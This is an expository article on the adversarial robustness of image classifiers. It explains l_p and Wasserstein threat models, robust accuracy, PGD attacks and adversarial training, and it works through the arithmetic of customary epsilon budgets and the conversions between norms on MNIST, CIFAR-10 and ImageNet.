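# Robustness of image classifiers under l_p and Wasserstein threat models: what a small epsilon budget does and does not guarantee

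## What a threat model is and what a robustness claim says

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit or a kind of animal. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary images can fail on images that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. Work on adversarial robustness measures how badly they fail and tries to build classifiers that fail less. The resulting accuracy claims nearly always apply only when the image is changed by at most some small amount, epsilon (ε), and they mean little unless the reader knows how that change is measured.

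A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Researchers usually rescale the numbers so that 0 is darkest and 1 is brightest. An image with n numbers is then a point in [0,1]^n, and the classifier is a function f that gives a label to every such point, most of which look like static. Ordinary image files store 8 bits per number, so neighbouring values are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart after rescaling.

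Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour images at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image, in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. The usual version of ImageNet contains photographs of many sizes in 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly take a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

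### How the subject began

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the current wave of work with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation routine to find the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would produce a wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On ImageNet, these looked identical to the originals.

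The best-known picture in the field appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It shows a photograph of a panda, a pattern of noise, and the sum of the two, which still looks like the same panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), which reprints the figure, notes that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the sum a gibbon. The noise had an ε of 0.007, which is a single 8-bit step on GoogLeNet's internal number scale.

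Goodfellow and his co-authors made the perturbed image with a single gradient computation. A classifier's loss is a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and moved every value up or down by ε, whichever way raised the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. They explained its effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. With ε at 0.004 and m at 0.01, the shift is about 0.03 for an MNIST image and about 6 for an ImageNet crop, though each pixel value moves by only about one step on the 8-bit scale.

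Adversarial machine learning predates the panda example. *Wild Patterns* (2017), another survey, calls 2014 a mistaken start date and points to earlier attacks on linear spam filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade several common kinds of classifier. The image work introduced a preoccupation with tiny changes to a given input, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace to the surprise of the 2013 result on image classifiers. A spammer does not need to keep changes small and will write whatever gets the advertisement delivered.

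### Threat model and perturbation set

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence should hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, a claim that sets no limits on the attacker is easy to refute because the attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon.

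In work on image classifiers the goals and the knowledge tend to stay fixed. Any wrong label counts as a success, and the attacker knows everything about the network, since a defence that depends on keeping its design secret is not worth much. The capabilities are what vary from paper to paper, and there "threat model" usually means two things only: a distance d between images and a budget ε. Together they fix the perturbation set, all the images that the attacker may submit in place of a given image x:

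S(x) = { x' in [0,1]^n : d(x, x') ≤ ε }

The usual distances are the l_p norms, which measure the size of the pixel-by-pixel difference between x' and x. The most common, l_inf, is the largest change to any single value. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed the Wasserstein distance instead, which treats brightness as mass and measures how much of it must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other.

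A stated threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. If researchers claim their defence is robust to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, fooling it with a different kind of change would be a useful finding, but Carlini and colleagues would not count the defence as broken, because the researchers never claimed it would withstand such changes.

### Robust accuracy

For a test set of N images x with correct labels y, robust accuracy is

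(1/N) × the number of test images for which f(x') = y for every x' in S(x)

Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images x for which the classifier correctly labels every image in the perturbation set S(x). Suppose a classifier correctly labels nine of ten unmodified test images, but for four of those nine, it mislabels some image in the perturbation set. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. A test image counts as a failure whether its perturbation set contains one mislabeled image or billions, and however hard they are to find. Because S(x) includes x itself, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

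The measure takes the worst case within each perturbation set but averages across images. Gilmer and colleagues stress this because people easily read the number as a guarantee. In the example, an attacker succeeds half the time on a random image, but every time if allowed to choose the image. An attacker with that choice doesn't need to alter anything and can submit ordinary test images until one is misclassified. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works on any classifier with a clean accuracy below 100%. Many of the defences they reviewed lowered clean accuracy, which made the classifier easier to attack in this way.

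The formula also takes S as given, so it does not show whether the chosen distance and budget resemble what a real attacker, or bad weather, would do to an image. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model that natural changes in the data do not imply. Carlini and colleagues concede that l_p robustness does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models. They defend the l_p norms because a classifier that fails against l_p changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones as well. A low l_p robustness score is therefore more informative than a high one.

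Robust accuracy describes the perturbation sets around the N test images. A new photograph has its own perturbation set, and the test result gives only statistical evidence about it, to the extent that the photograph comes from the same source as the test images.

The formula compares f(x') with y, the correct label of the original image, so it assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. This assumption is the easiest to miss. If the attacker has turned a 3 into something that people read as a 5, the formula counts the answer "3" as robust and the correct answer "5" as an error.

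### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Nobody can check every image in S(x) one by one, so researchers search it for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method. It starts at x or at a random point in S(x) and repeats one update:

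new x' = projection onto S(x) of [ x' + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x') ]

The step, of size α, raises the loss but may move the image out of the perturbation set, so the projection then moves it to the nearest allowed image. For l_inf, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range [0,1]. For the Wasserstein distance, finding the nearest allowed image is itself an optimisation problem. The rest of the loop is the same, and Wong and colleagues write it for an arbitrary set around x. The image counts as not robust if PGD finds a wrong label, but if PGD finds none, a better search might still succeed.

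Adversarial training puts this loop inside ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum over a maximum, where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x', y) over x' in S(x) ]

In practice, for each training image, PGD looks for the x' in S(x) with the highest loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x' with the original label y. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an earlier version on MNIST with their one-step method, and the error rate on images attacked in the same way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or above, so the gain came from training on the worst changes the attack could find rather than from exposure to noisy images.

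### Why a distance took the place of a judge

The field's original goal was broader than robustness to small changes. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with no mention of a starting image or the size of the change. But an output is a mistake only if the input has a right answer, and for an arbitrary point in [0,1]^n only a person can supply one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) says the field turned to small changes because the broad definition, which relies on a human judge for every input, was too hard to work with.

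*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles and attackers could submit any image. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed that the image was plainly one of the two and the classifier confidently named the other. Because people had to look at each entry, the rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. Mądry and colleagues worked within an l_inf budget, so nobody had to look at the results when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around a single image.

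An ε-ball threat model gives every image within ε of a labelled image the same label, so no one has to label the new images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes this as a way to get labels for points outside the dataset when human labelling is slow and expensive. It calls the result a toy game that is useful for basic research but is not a model of real security problems. Adversarial training relies on the same assumption each time it pairs an altered image with the original label y.

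### Small, unnoticed, same label

The word "small" is now used for three separate properties of an altered image. The first is that the image is close to the original in the chosen distance, which can be calculated. The second is that viewers don't notice the change, which depends on the viewer, the screen and the viewing time. The third is that the correct label stays the same, which depends on what careful people would call the picture. All three hold for the panda image, which is probably why they were so easy to confuse.

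Researchers still disagree about what the epsilon budget is for. According to *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which proposes a way to test attack images on people, researchers restricted the l_p norm to keep their changes imperceptible. Mądry and colleagues want S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture "perceptual similarity". Carlini and colleagues assume that small changes do not change an image's true class, and Goodfellow says the adversarial game should not be mainly about human perception.

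It is fairly safe to assume that viewers who cannot tell x' from x will give both the same label, but images that get the same label often look different. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range at every pixel, which anyone can see. They argued that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) quotes Elsayed and colleagues, who call it a misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. If they were, none could exist for humans, since a person who changes their answer has perceived a change.

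Without evidence about the particular norm, budget and dataset, a small distance does not imply that a change is subtle to a viewer or that it preserves the image's class. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A large distance does not rule out either property. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but Gilmer and colleagues consider it large in any l_p norm for most images.

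An attacker's goal determines whether the changes must be undetectable or only have to preserve the content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but the changes to the video can be obvious, such as odd cropping or a thick border, because viewers will tolerate them as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and as of 2018 they had not found a compelling one.

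### Two uses of the word "transfer"

"Transfer" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In the older sense, an attack image transfers when it was built to fool one classifier and also fools another under the same threat model. This often happens even when the two networks differ in design or training data, so an attacker can build images using a substitute network without access to the real target. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave an adversarially trained MNIST network attack images built against an ordinary one, it misclassified 19.6% of them. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images built against the adversarially trained one.

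To see whether robustness transfers between threat models, a network trained or tested against one kind of change is tested against another. Wong and colleagues did this with networks provably robust to l_inf changes, and found that some, but not all, of that robustness carried over to Wasserstein changes, which move brightness between pixels.

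## Which images an l_p budget admits

Every l_p norm works on the same list of numbers, the differences δ = x' − x between the altered image and the original. The list has d entries, one for each value in the image, and the norms differ in how they reduce it to a single size:

- l_0 is the number of values that changed at all.
- l_1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- l_2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
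- l_inf is the largest change to any one value.

Apart from l_0, the l_p measures all come from one formula, (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), where δ_i is the change to the i-th value in the image. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives l_1 or l_2, and l_inf is the limit as p grows. l_0 counts the values that change. It is called a norm but isn't one, because doubling a change leaves the count the same. The survey *Adversarial Examples* describes l_0 as the number of altered pixels, which is right for grey images, but recolouring one pixel of a colour image can alter three values.

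Which of two changes to an image is smaller can depend on the norm. Changing one value by 0.5 and changing a hundred values by 0.05 each both produce a change of l_2 length 0.5. The single-value change is ten times larger than the other in l_inf, but ten times smaller in l_1.

### How an attacker spends each budget

Close to the original image, the loss is roughly linear, so changing value i by δ_i adds about w_i·δ_i to it, where w is the gradient. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the change that raises a linear loss most within each ball. Under l_inf, it is the fast gradient sign step, which moves every value by the full ε. Under l_2, every value moves in proportion to its gradient. Under l_1, the whole budget goes to the one value with the largest gradient, because a unit of change has the most effect there. An l_0 budget of k values behaves much like l_1, except that the attacker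 can push each of the k values to the limit of its range.

The usual l_1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but each value must stay between 0 and 1, so the budget cannot all go to one value. The best step therefore pushes values to 0 or 1, in order of decreasing gradient size, until the budget runs out. In a random image, a value can move 0.5 on average in the required direction, so a budget of 12 covers a little over 24 of the 3,072 values.

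Even so, an l_1 attack doesn't have to be this concentrated to succeed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained classifier they tested, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, and the median was 97%. With one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate only from 96.0% to 92.7%. The l_1 budget had allowed large changes to a few values, but most of the attacks' success didn't depend on them. Results for adversarially trained classifiers were more mixed.

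The exponent p need not be 1, 2 or infinity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine network designs on four datasets, using values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. To compare attacks of equal strength, they set ε for each p at the point where the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They measured how sparse each change to the image was (how far it was concentrated in a few values) and how smooth (how gradually it varied across the image).

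Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3, although l_1 is usually expected to give the sparsest changes. On adversarially trained classifiers, this peak was the highest point of the whole range. The choice of attack explains part of this result. Duhme and colleagues used a different attack at p = 1 because the one they used for other values of p doesn't work there. When they compared the l_1 attack at p = 1 with the other attack at p = 1.01, where the balls are almost identical, the l_1 attack altered more values on most models.

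They put the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness at p between 1.3 and 1.5, with convolutional networks near 1.3 and transformers usually somewhat higher. That range depends on how they scored the compromise: they rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p whose lowest score was highest. The measures are also computed from pixel values, so they don't show which changes people would notice. On adversarially trained classifiers, attacks with p close to 1 had to alter almost the entire image, although l_1 is usually associated with changing only a few pixels.

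### The customary budgets

On the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are the usual budgets:

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet (224 by 224) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3, sometimes 2 | 255 |

The l_inf column is the most settled. The l_1 column is the least: Shirian and colleagues used 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

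Only a few of these budgets have been justified. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an 8-bit image file can't record a change much smaller than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to one. This argument is sound for a budget below one step of the 8-bit scale, but the customary budgets are four steps on ImageNet and eight on CIFAR-10.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their MNIST budget of 0.25 on the grounds that nearly all the pixels are either "ink" or "no ink". The same reasoning holds for the later customary budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used. After a change of at most 0.3, a pixel that was 0 is at most 0.3 and a pixel that was 1 is at least 0.7, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 recovers the original exactly. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn a black-and-white digit into a uniform grey square. The argument doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate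 pixel values matter.

The budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 also goes back to Mądry and colleagues, and later work has mostly kept it by custom. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses the l_inf budgets in the table and an l_2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. It takes thresholds "established in the literature" and describes them as chosen so that the true label should stay the same. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, keeps 8/255 on most datasets because previous work used it, but uses 3/255 for one set of greyscale medical images to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid accidentally altering the true label.

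Other researchers have judged perturbation sizes by looking at attacked images. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the limit of visibility on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and the point where the class becomes hard to recognise at 30/255. A budget of 8/255 is half the first threshold and just over a quarter of the second. Duhme and colleagues complain that ε is often chosen arbitrarily and justified by looking at some examples.

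Setting ε by how well an attack works is useful for comparing attacks but can't rank classifiers, since a stronger classifier gets a larger budget. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used attack performance more narrowly, to match l_2 budgets to its l_inf budgets. It matched an l_2 budget of 0.87 to an l_inf budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and 2.8 to 0.1 on MNIST. In both cases the l_2 budget is the l_inf budget times the square root of d, the number of input dimensions, which is also the radius of the smallest l_2 ball that contains the l_inf ball.

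*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives perhaps the most defensible interpretation of a budget. The defender picks ε, announces it as the level of protection, and claims nothing beyond it. This avoids overstating the protection, though the chosen level may not be useful.

### Converting between norms

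Let m be the largest change to any value. The squared l_2 length is a sum of d squares. One of them is m² and none is larger, so the sum lies between m² and d·m². Taking square roots gives

l_inf ≤ l_2 ≤ √d · l_inf

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when every value changes by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4.

An l_inf change of 8/255 can therefore have an l_2 length of up to 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which an attacker reaches by moving every value the full distance. That is three and a half times the customary l_2 budget of 0.5. An l_2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the l_inf ball around the same image only if the l_inf radius is at most 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. But the same l_2 ball lets the attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, sixteen times what the l_inf budget of 8/255 allows, so neither customary ball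 contains the other.

For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so an l_inf change of 4/255 can have an l_2 norm of up to 6.09, about twice the l_2 budget of 3. The l_2 ball of radius 3 contains l_inf balls of radius up to about 2/255. It also allows nine values to change from 0 to 1, enough to turn three black pixels white.

The next table gives the largest change, measured in each norm, that each commonly used ball allows. Entries that require moving a value by a full unit hold only if the value started at 0 or 1.

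| Ball | Largest l_inf | Largest l_2 | Largest l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_inf 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l_1 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| ImageNet, l_inf 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.09 | 2,361 |
| ImageNet, l_2 3 | 1 | 3 | 1,164 |
| ImageNet, l_1 255 | 1 | 16.0 | 255 |

For the same dataset, none of the three balls contains another, which is partly deliberate. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, note that researchers who want robustness under several norms at once choose the radii this way because a ball inside another would add no new images.

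Geometry guarantees that robustness in one norm carries over to another for every classifier only when the first norm's ball contains the second's. A network that is correct throughout the l_2 ball of radius 0.5 is therefore also correct for l_inf changes up to 2.3/255. Correctness throughout the l_inf ball of radius 8/255 guarantees correctness for l_2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget of 0.5. Real networks may be robust to larger changes, but this has to be measured.

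Together, an l_1 ball and an l_inf ball contain a somewhat larger l_2 ball than either does alone. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) calculates its radius, which is about 0.22 for the CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in l_1 and 8/255 in l_inf. The guarantee is larger for a linear classifier, because a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every point on a straight line between them. This filled-in shape contains an l_2 ball of radius about 0.6, roughly the square root of the product of the two budgets. For deep networks the square root is only a rule of thumb, but it helps explain one of the odder entries in the table of budgets. Croce and Hein started from an ImageNet model trained at an l_2 budget of 3 but tested at 2, partly because the square root of 255 × 4/255 is 2.

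Drawings of a circle and a square make the l_2 and l_inf balls look more alike than they are in high dimensions. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) compares l_2 and l_inf balls of equal volume and shows that the fraction they share shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. Even at the dimension of an MNIST image, a random point from one ball is very unlikely to lie in the other. We can infer less about attacks from this than it seems, because attackers don't pick points at random.

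### Resolution and pixel scale

Replacing each pixel of a 32 by 32 image with a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels enlarges the image to 224 by 224 without otherwise changing how it looks. If an attacker's change is enlarged the same way, its l_inf norm stays the same, its l_2 norm grows by a factor of 7 and its l_1 norm grows by a factor of 49. An l_2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 thus corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet, so the customary ImageNet budget of 3 is slightly stricter than the CIFAR-10 budget, even though the number is six times as large.

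Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, turn this into a rule that sets the l_p budget to d^(1/p) times the l_inf budget, which itself needs no adjustment. They point out that the rule also keeps the ratio of image strength to change strength constant, and they think the eye responds to something like that ratio. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) scales its l_2 budget with √d for the related reason that the length of ordinary random noise grows at the same rate. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) avoids the problem for l_1 by stating the average change per value. On that scale, an l_1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 is almost exactly one 8-bit step per value, and a budget of 255 on ImageNet is less than half a step.

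In practice, papers choose budgets less precisely. For images of ImageNet size, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) pairs an l_inf budget of 3/255 with an l_2 budget of 5, citing the √d inequality, though the exact figure is nearer 4.6. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests an MNIST network at an l_inf budget of 8/255 and an l_2 budget of 0.5, and labels both "medium". Those are the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, and 8/255 is only about a tenth of the customary l_inf budget of 0.3 for MNIST.

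RobustBench lets ImageNet classifiers take inputs at different resolutions but holds all of them to 4/255, because an l_inf limit applies to each value separately. A larger image still gives the attacker more values to change. Goodfellow and colleagues had estimated that the effect of an attack grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because networks with more inputs start out with smaller weights. They proved this for untrained networks, then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 by 256. Vulnerability still rose with image size, though less so when training penalised steep responses to the input more strongly.

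The value of ε also depends on the scale of the pixel values. An l_∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale becomes 8 on the 0–255 scale, and an l_2 budget of 0.5 becomes 127.5. Many networks take standardised inputs, where each colour channel has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 attack at ε = 0.1 on data they had preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their ε is not a tenth of the brightness range and can't be compared directly with 8/255.

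### The limit to valid pixel values

The perturbation set includes only points in [0,1]^d, so it is often smaller than the full ball. Under l_inf, this narrows the range of dark and bright pixels. In an 8-bit image with a budget of 8/255, a mid-grey value can take 17 levels, but a black value can take only 9 because it can only get brighter. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are mid-range, the ball at this budget contains about 10^3,780 different 8-bit images. On MNIST, nearly every value is at or close to 0 or 1, so the limit removes about half the range of almost every pixel.

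Restricting images to the valid range matters most for l_1, where the budget is much larger than the amount any single value can change. Some earlier attacks first moved the image to the nearest point of the l_1 ball and then clipped it to the valid range. Suppose the l_1 budget is 1, and an attack proposes raising one value by 2 and another by 0.4, but the first can rise by only 0.1 before leaving the valid range. The nearest point of the ball raises the first value by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Clipping then reduces the first increase to 0.1, leaving nine tenths of the budget unused. The nearest image that respects both limits raises the values by 0.1 and 0.4. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that the two-step method keeps the attack from reaching part of the perturbation set, and that earlier work had overestimated l_1 robustness.

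### A one-pixel shift

All l_p norms compare each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the original, so shifting a fine texture slightly can produce a large l_p distance. For example, if an image has vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.25 and 0.75, shifting it sideways by one pixel and continuing the pattern at the edge swaps the light and dark stripes, which changes every pixel value by 0.5.

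That is an l_inf change of 0.5 (127.5/255), which exceeds even the MNIST budget of 0.3. At CIFAR-10 size, the l_2 change is 27.7, or 55 times the budget of 0.5, and the l_1 change is 1,536, or 128 times the budget of 12. At ImageNet size, the l_2 change is 194, or about 65 times the budget of 3. Few viewers would notice a difference if they saw the two images one after the other.

Stripes are an extreme case, chosen to make the sums easy, and a photograph of a clear sky would change far less. But one sharp edge is enough to exceed an l_inf budget. If any two neighbouring pixels along the direction of the shift differ by more than 8/255, the shifted image is outside the CIFAR-10 ball. Borji makes the same point with a slightly shifted or rotated MNIST digit. Such a shift is small in Wasserstein distance.

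## Which images a Wasserstein budget admits

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves.

### Transport plans and their cost

A transport plan is a table Π with one row and one column for every pixel. The entry Π_ij is the brightness that goes from pixel i to pixel j, and Π_ii is what stays at pixel i. No entry can be negative. Row i must add up to x_i, the brightness that pixel i starts with, and column j must add up to x'_j, the brightness that pixel j ends with. A second table, the cost matrix C, gives the price of moving one unit from i to j. This is usually the straight-line distance between the two pixels, with neighbours one unit apart. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

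W(x, x') = minimum over Π of [ sum over all i and j of Π_ij · C_ij ]

Researchers state the budget relative to the image's total mass, which is the sum of its pixel values. A radius ε of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels or 1% by ten. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) adds up mass times distance for every move and caps the sum at ε times the total mass. Other papers first divide each image by its total mass, so that its values add up to 1. In colour images, brightness moves only within its own channel, so red light can shift to a neighbouring pixel but can't turn blue.

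Some definitions raise the distance moved to a power p. With p = 2, moving a unit ten pixels counts a hundred times as much as moving it one pixel. The attacks described here use p = 1.

For a single row of pixels, the Wasserstein distance can be computed without searching for the best transport plan, by adding up the amounts of brightness that have to cross each border between neighbouring pixels (Levine and Feizi, 2019, *Wasserstein Smoothing*). In two dimensions, a similar rule holds if distance is measured in horizontal plus vertical steps, but finding the set of crossings with the smallest total requires a search. The result differs from the straight-line version by a factor of at most √2.

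Wong and colleagues introduced their threat model with a six-pixel image, comparing a one-pixel shift with an overall greying. For example, shifting the row 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 right by one pixel gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. This moves one unit of mass across each of the first three borders between pixels, so the transport distance is 3, or 1 after division by the total mass of 3. Greying every pixel to 0.5 moves 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units across the five borders, for a total of 4.5, or 1.5 after division. The greying is therefore the larger change in Wasserstein distance, although it is the smaller one in l_inf, at 0.5 against 1 for the shift.

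### The brightness flaw

Dividing each image by the sum of its pixel values removes information about its overall brightness. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that the original definition therefore let an attacker dim an image without using any of the budget. They divided the MNIST test images by 30, which left the Wasserstein distance at 0, and the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

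The dimmed digits were nearly black, since a fully white pixel drops to between 8 and 9 on the 8-bit scale. Better training could not have solved the problem, because if dimming doesn't count against the budget, the attacker can continue until every digit is almost the same black square. A network gives nearly identical images the same label, so unless it rescales brightness before classifying, it can classify at most one of the ten digits correctly. Wong and colleagues' own attack never exploited this, because it restored each altered image to the original's total brightness.

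Hu and colleagues wrote that condition into the definition, along with the limit to valid pixel values:

S(x) = { x' in [0,1]^n : W(x, x') ≤ ε, and x' has the same total mass as x }

As printed, Hu and colleagues' formula normalises each colour channel separately but fixes only the total of all three, so an attacker could scale red up and blue down, tinting the whole picture at a distance of 0. They presumably meant each channel to keep its own total, since they let mass move only within channels. Levine and Feizi state that condition explicitly.

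Keeping pixel values valid is also harder under a Wasserstein budget than under an l_p norm. Clipping an image to the range from 0 to 1 never increases its l_p distance from the original. In a Wasserstein attack, clipping removes mass, and Wu and colleagues note that the distance is undefined when two images have different total mass. When Hu and colleagues combined clipping with stronger attacks, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

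The corrected set excludes some tiny changes. Brightening a single pixel by one 8-bit step changes the total mass, so no Wasserstein radius admits it, although every usual l_p budget does. For an all-white image, the set contains only the image itself, because every other valid image has less mass.

### Two examples at CIFAR-10 size

The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with a mean of 0.47, about average for the dataset, add up to about 1,444. The largest budget that Wu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 was 0.005, which lets the attacker move about 7.2 units of brightness by one pixel. The attacker can therefore raise about 14 colour values by 0.5 and lower 14 neighbouring ones by the same amount. Each of these changes is far outside the usual l_inf budget, and together they have an l_2 length of about 2.7, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5.

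Brightening the right half of a uniform grey image, with every value at 0.5, by 8/255 and darkening the left half by the same amount stays within the l_inf budget. But about 3.1% of the mass has to move from left to right, over an average of 16 pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.5, which is a hundred times the budget of 0.005.

If the same steps of 8/255 alternate from pixel to pixel in a checkerboard, the mass moves only one pixel and the distance falls to 0.031, which is still six times the budget. The two patterns have the same size in every l_p norm.

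Near the original image, moving one unit of brightness from pixel i to pixel j raises the loss by about w_j − w_i, where w is the gradient, and uses C_ij of the budget. An attacker therefore gains most by moving brightness between close pixels with very different gradients, and a budget of 0.005 runs out after a few such moves. In practice, Wu and colleagues' more exact search found changes that affected only a few pixels. Wong and colleagues had reported that Wasserstein changes follow the shapes in an image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a smoothing term in the earlier, approximate search, and they reproduced the effect by strengthening the same kind of term in one of their own attacks.

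The MNIST budgets were much larger, from 0.1 to 0.5. A digit with a mean pixel value of 0.13, roughly the average, has a total mass of only about 100, so a budget of 0.5 moves about 50 units by one pixel. The black background has no brightness to move, and the white core of a stroke can't get any brighter, so changes that move mass only a short distance have to happen mostly along the edges of strokes.

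### Bounds from the l_1 norm

Moving an amount m from one pixel to another lowers one value by m and raises another by m, so it adds at most 2m to the l_1 distance between the images. It adds at least m to the Wasserstein distance W, because different pixels are at least one unit apart. Summing over all the moves gives l_1 ≤ 2W, provided both distances use the same scale. Levine and Feizi prove this bound and show that equality is possible. For example, if an image's total mass of 1 sits on one pixel and half of it moves to an adjacent pixel, l_1 is 1 and W is 0.5.

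The bound in the other direction is loose. Half of the l_1 change is brightness that has to go somewhere else, and no trip is longer than D, the distance between opposite corners. For CIFAR-10, D is 43.8 pixels. For two images with the same total mass in each channel,

l_1 / 2 ≤ W ≤ (D / 2) · l_1

so at CIFAR-10 size, W can be anything from half of l_1 to about 22 times l_1. The checkerboard sits at the bottom of that range. At ImageNet size, D is about 315, and the range is seven times as wide.

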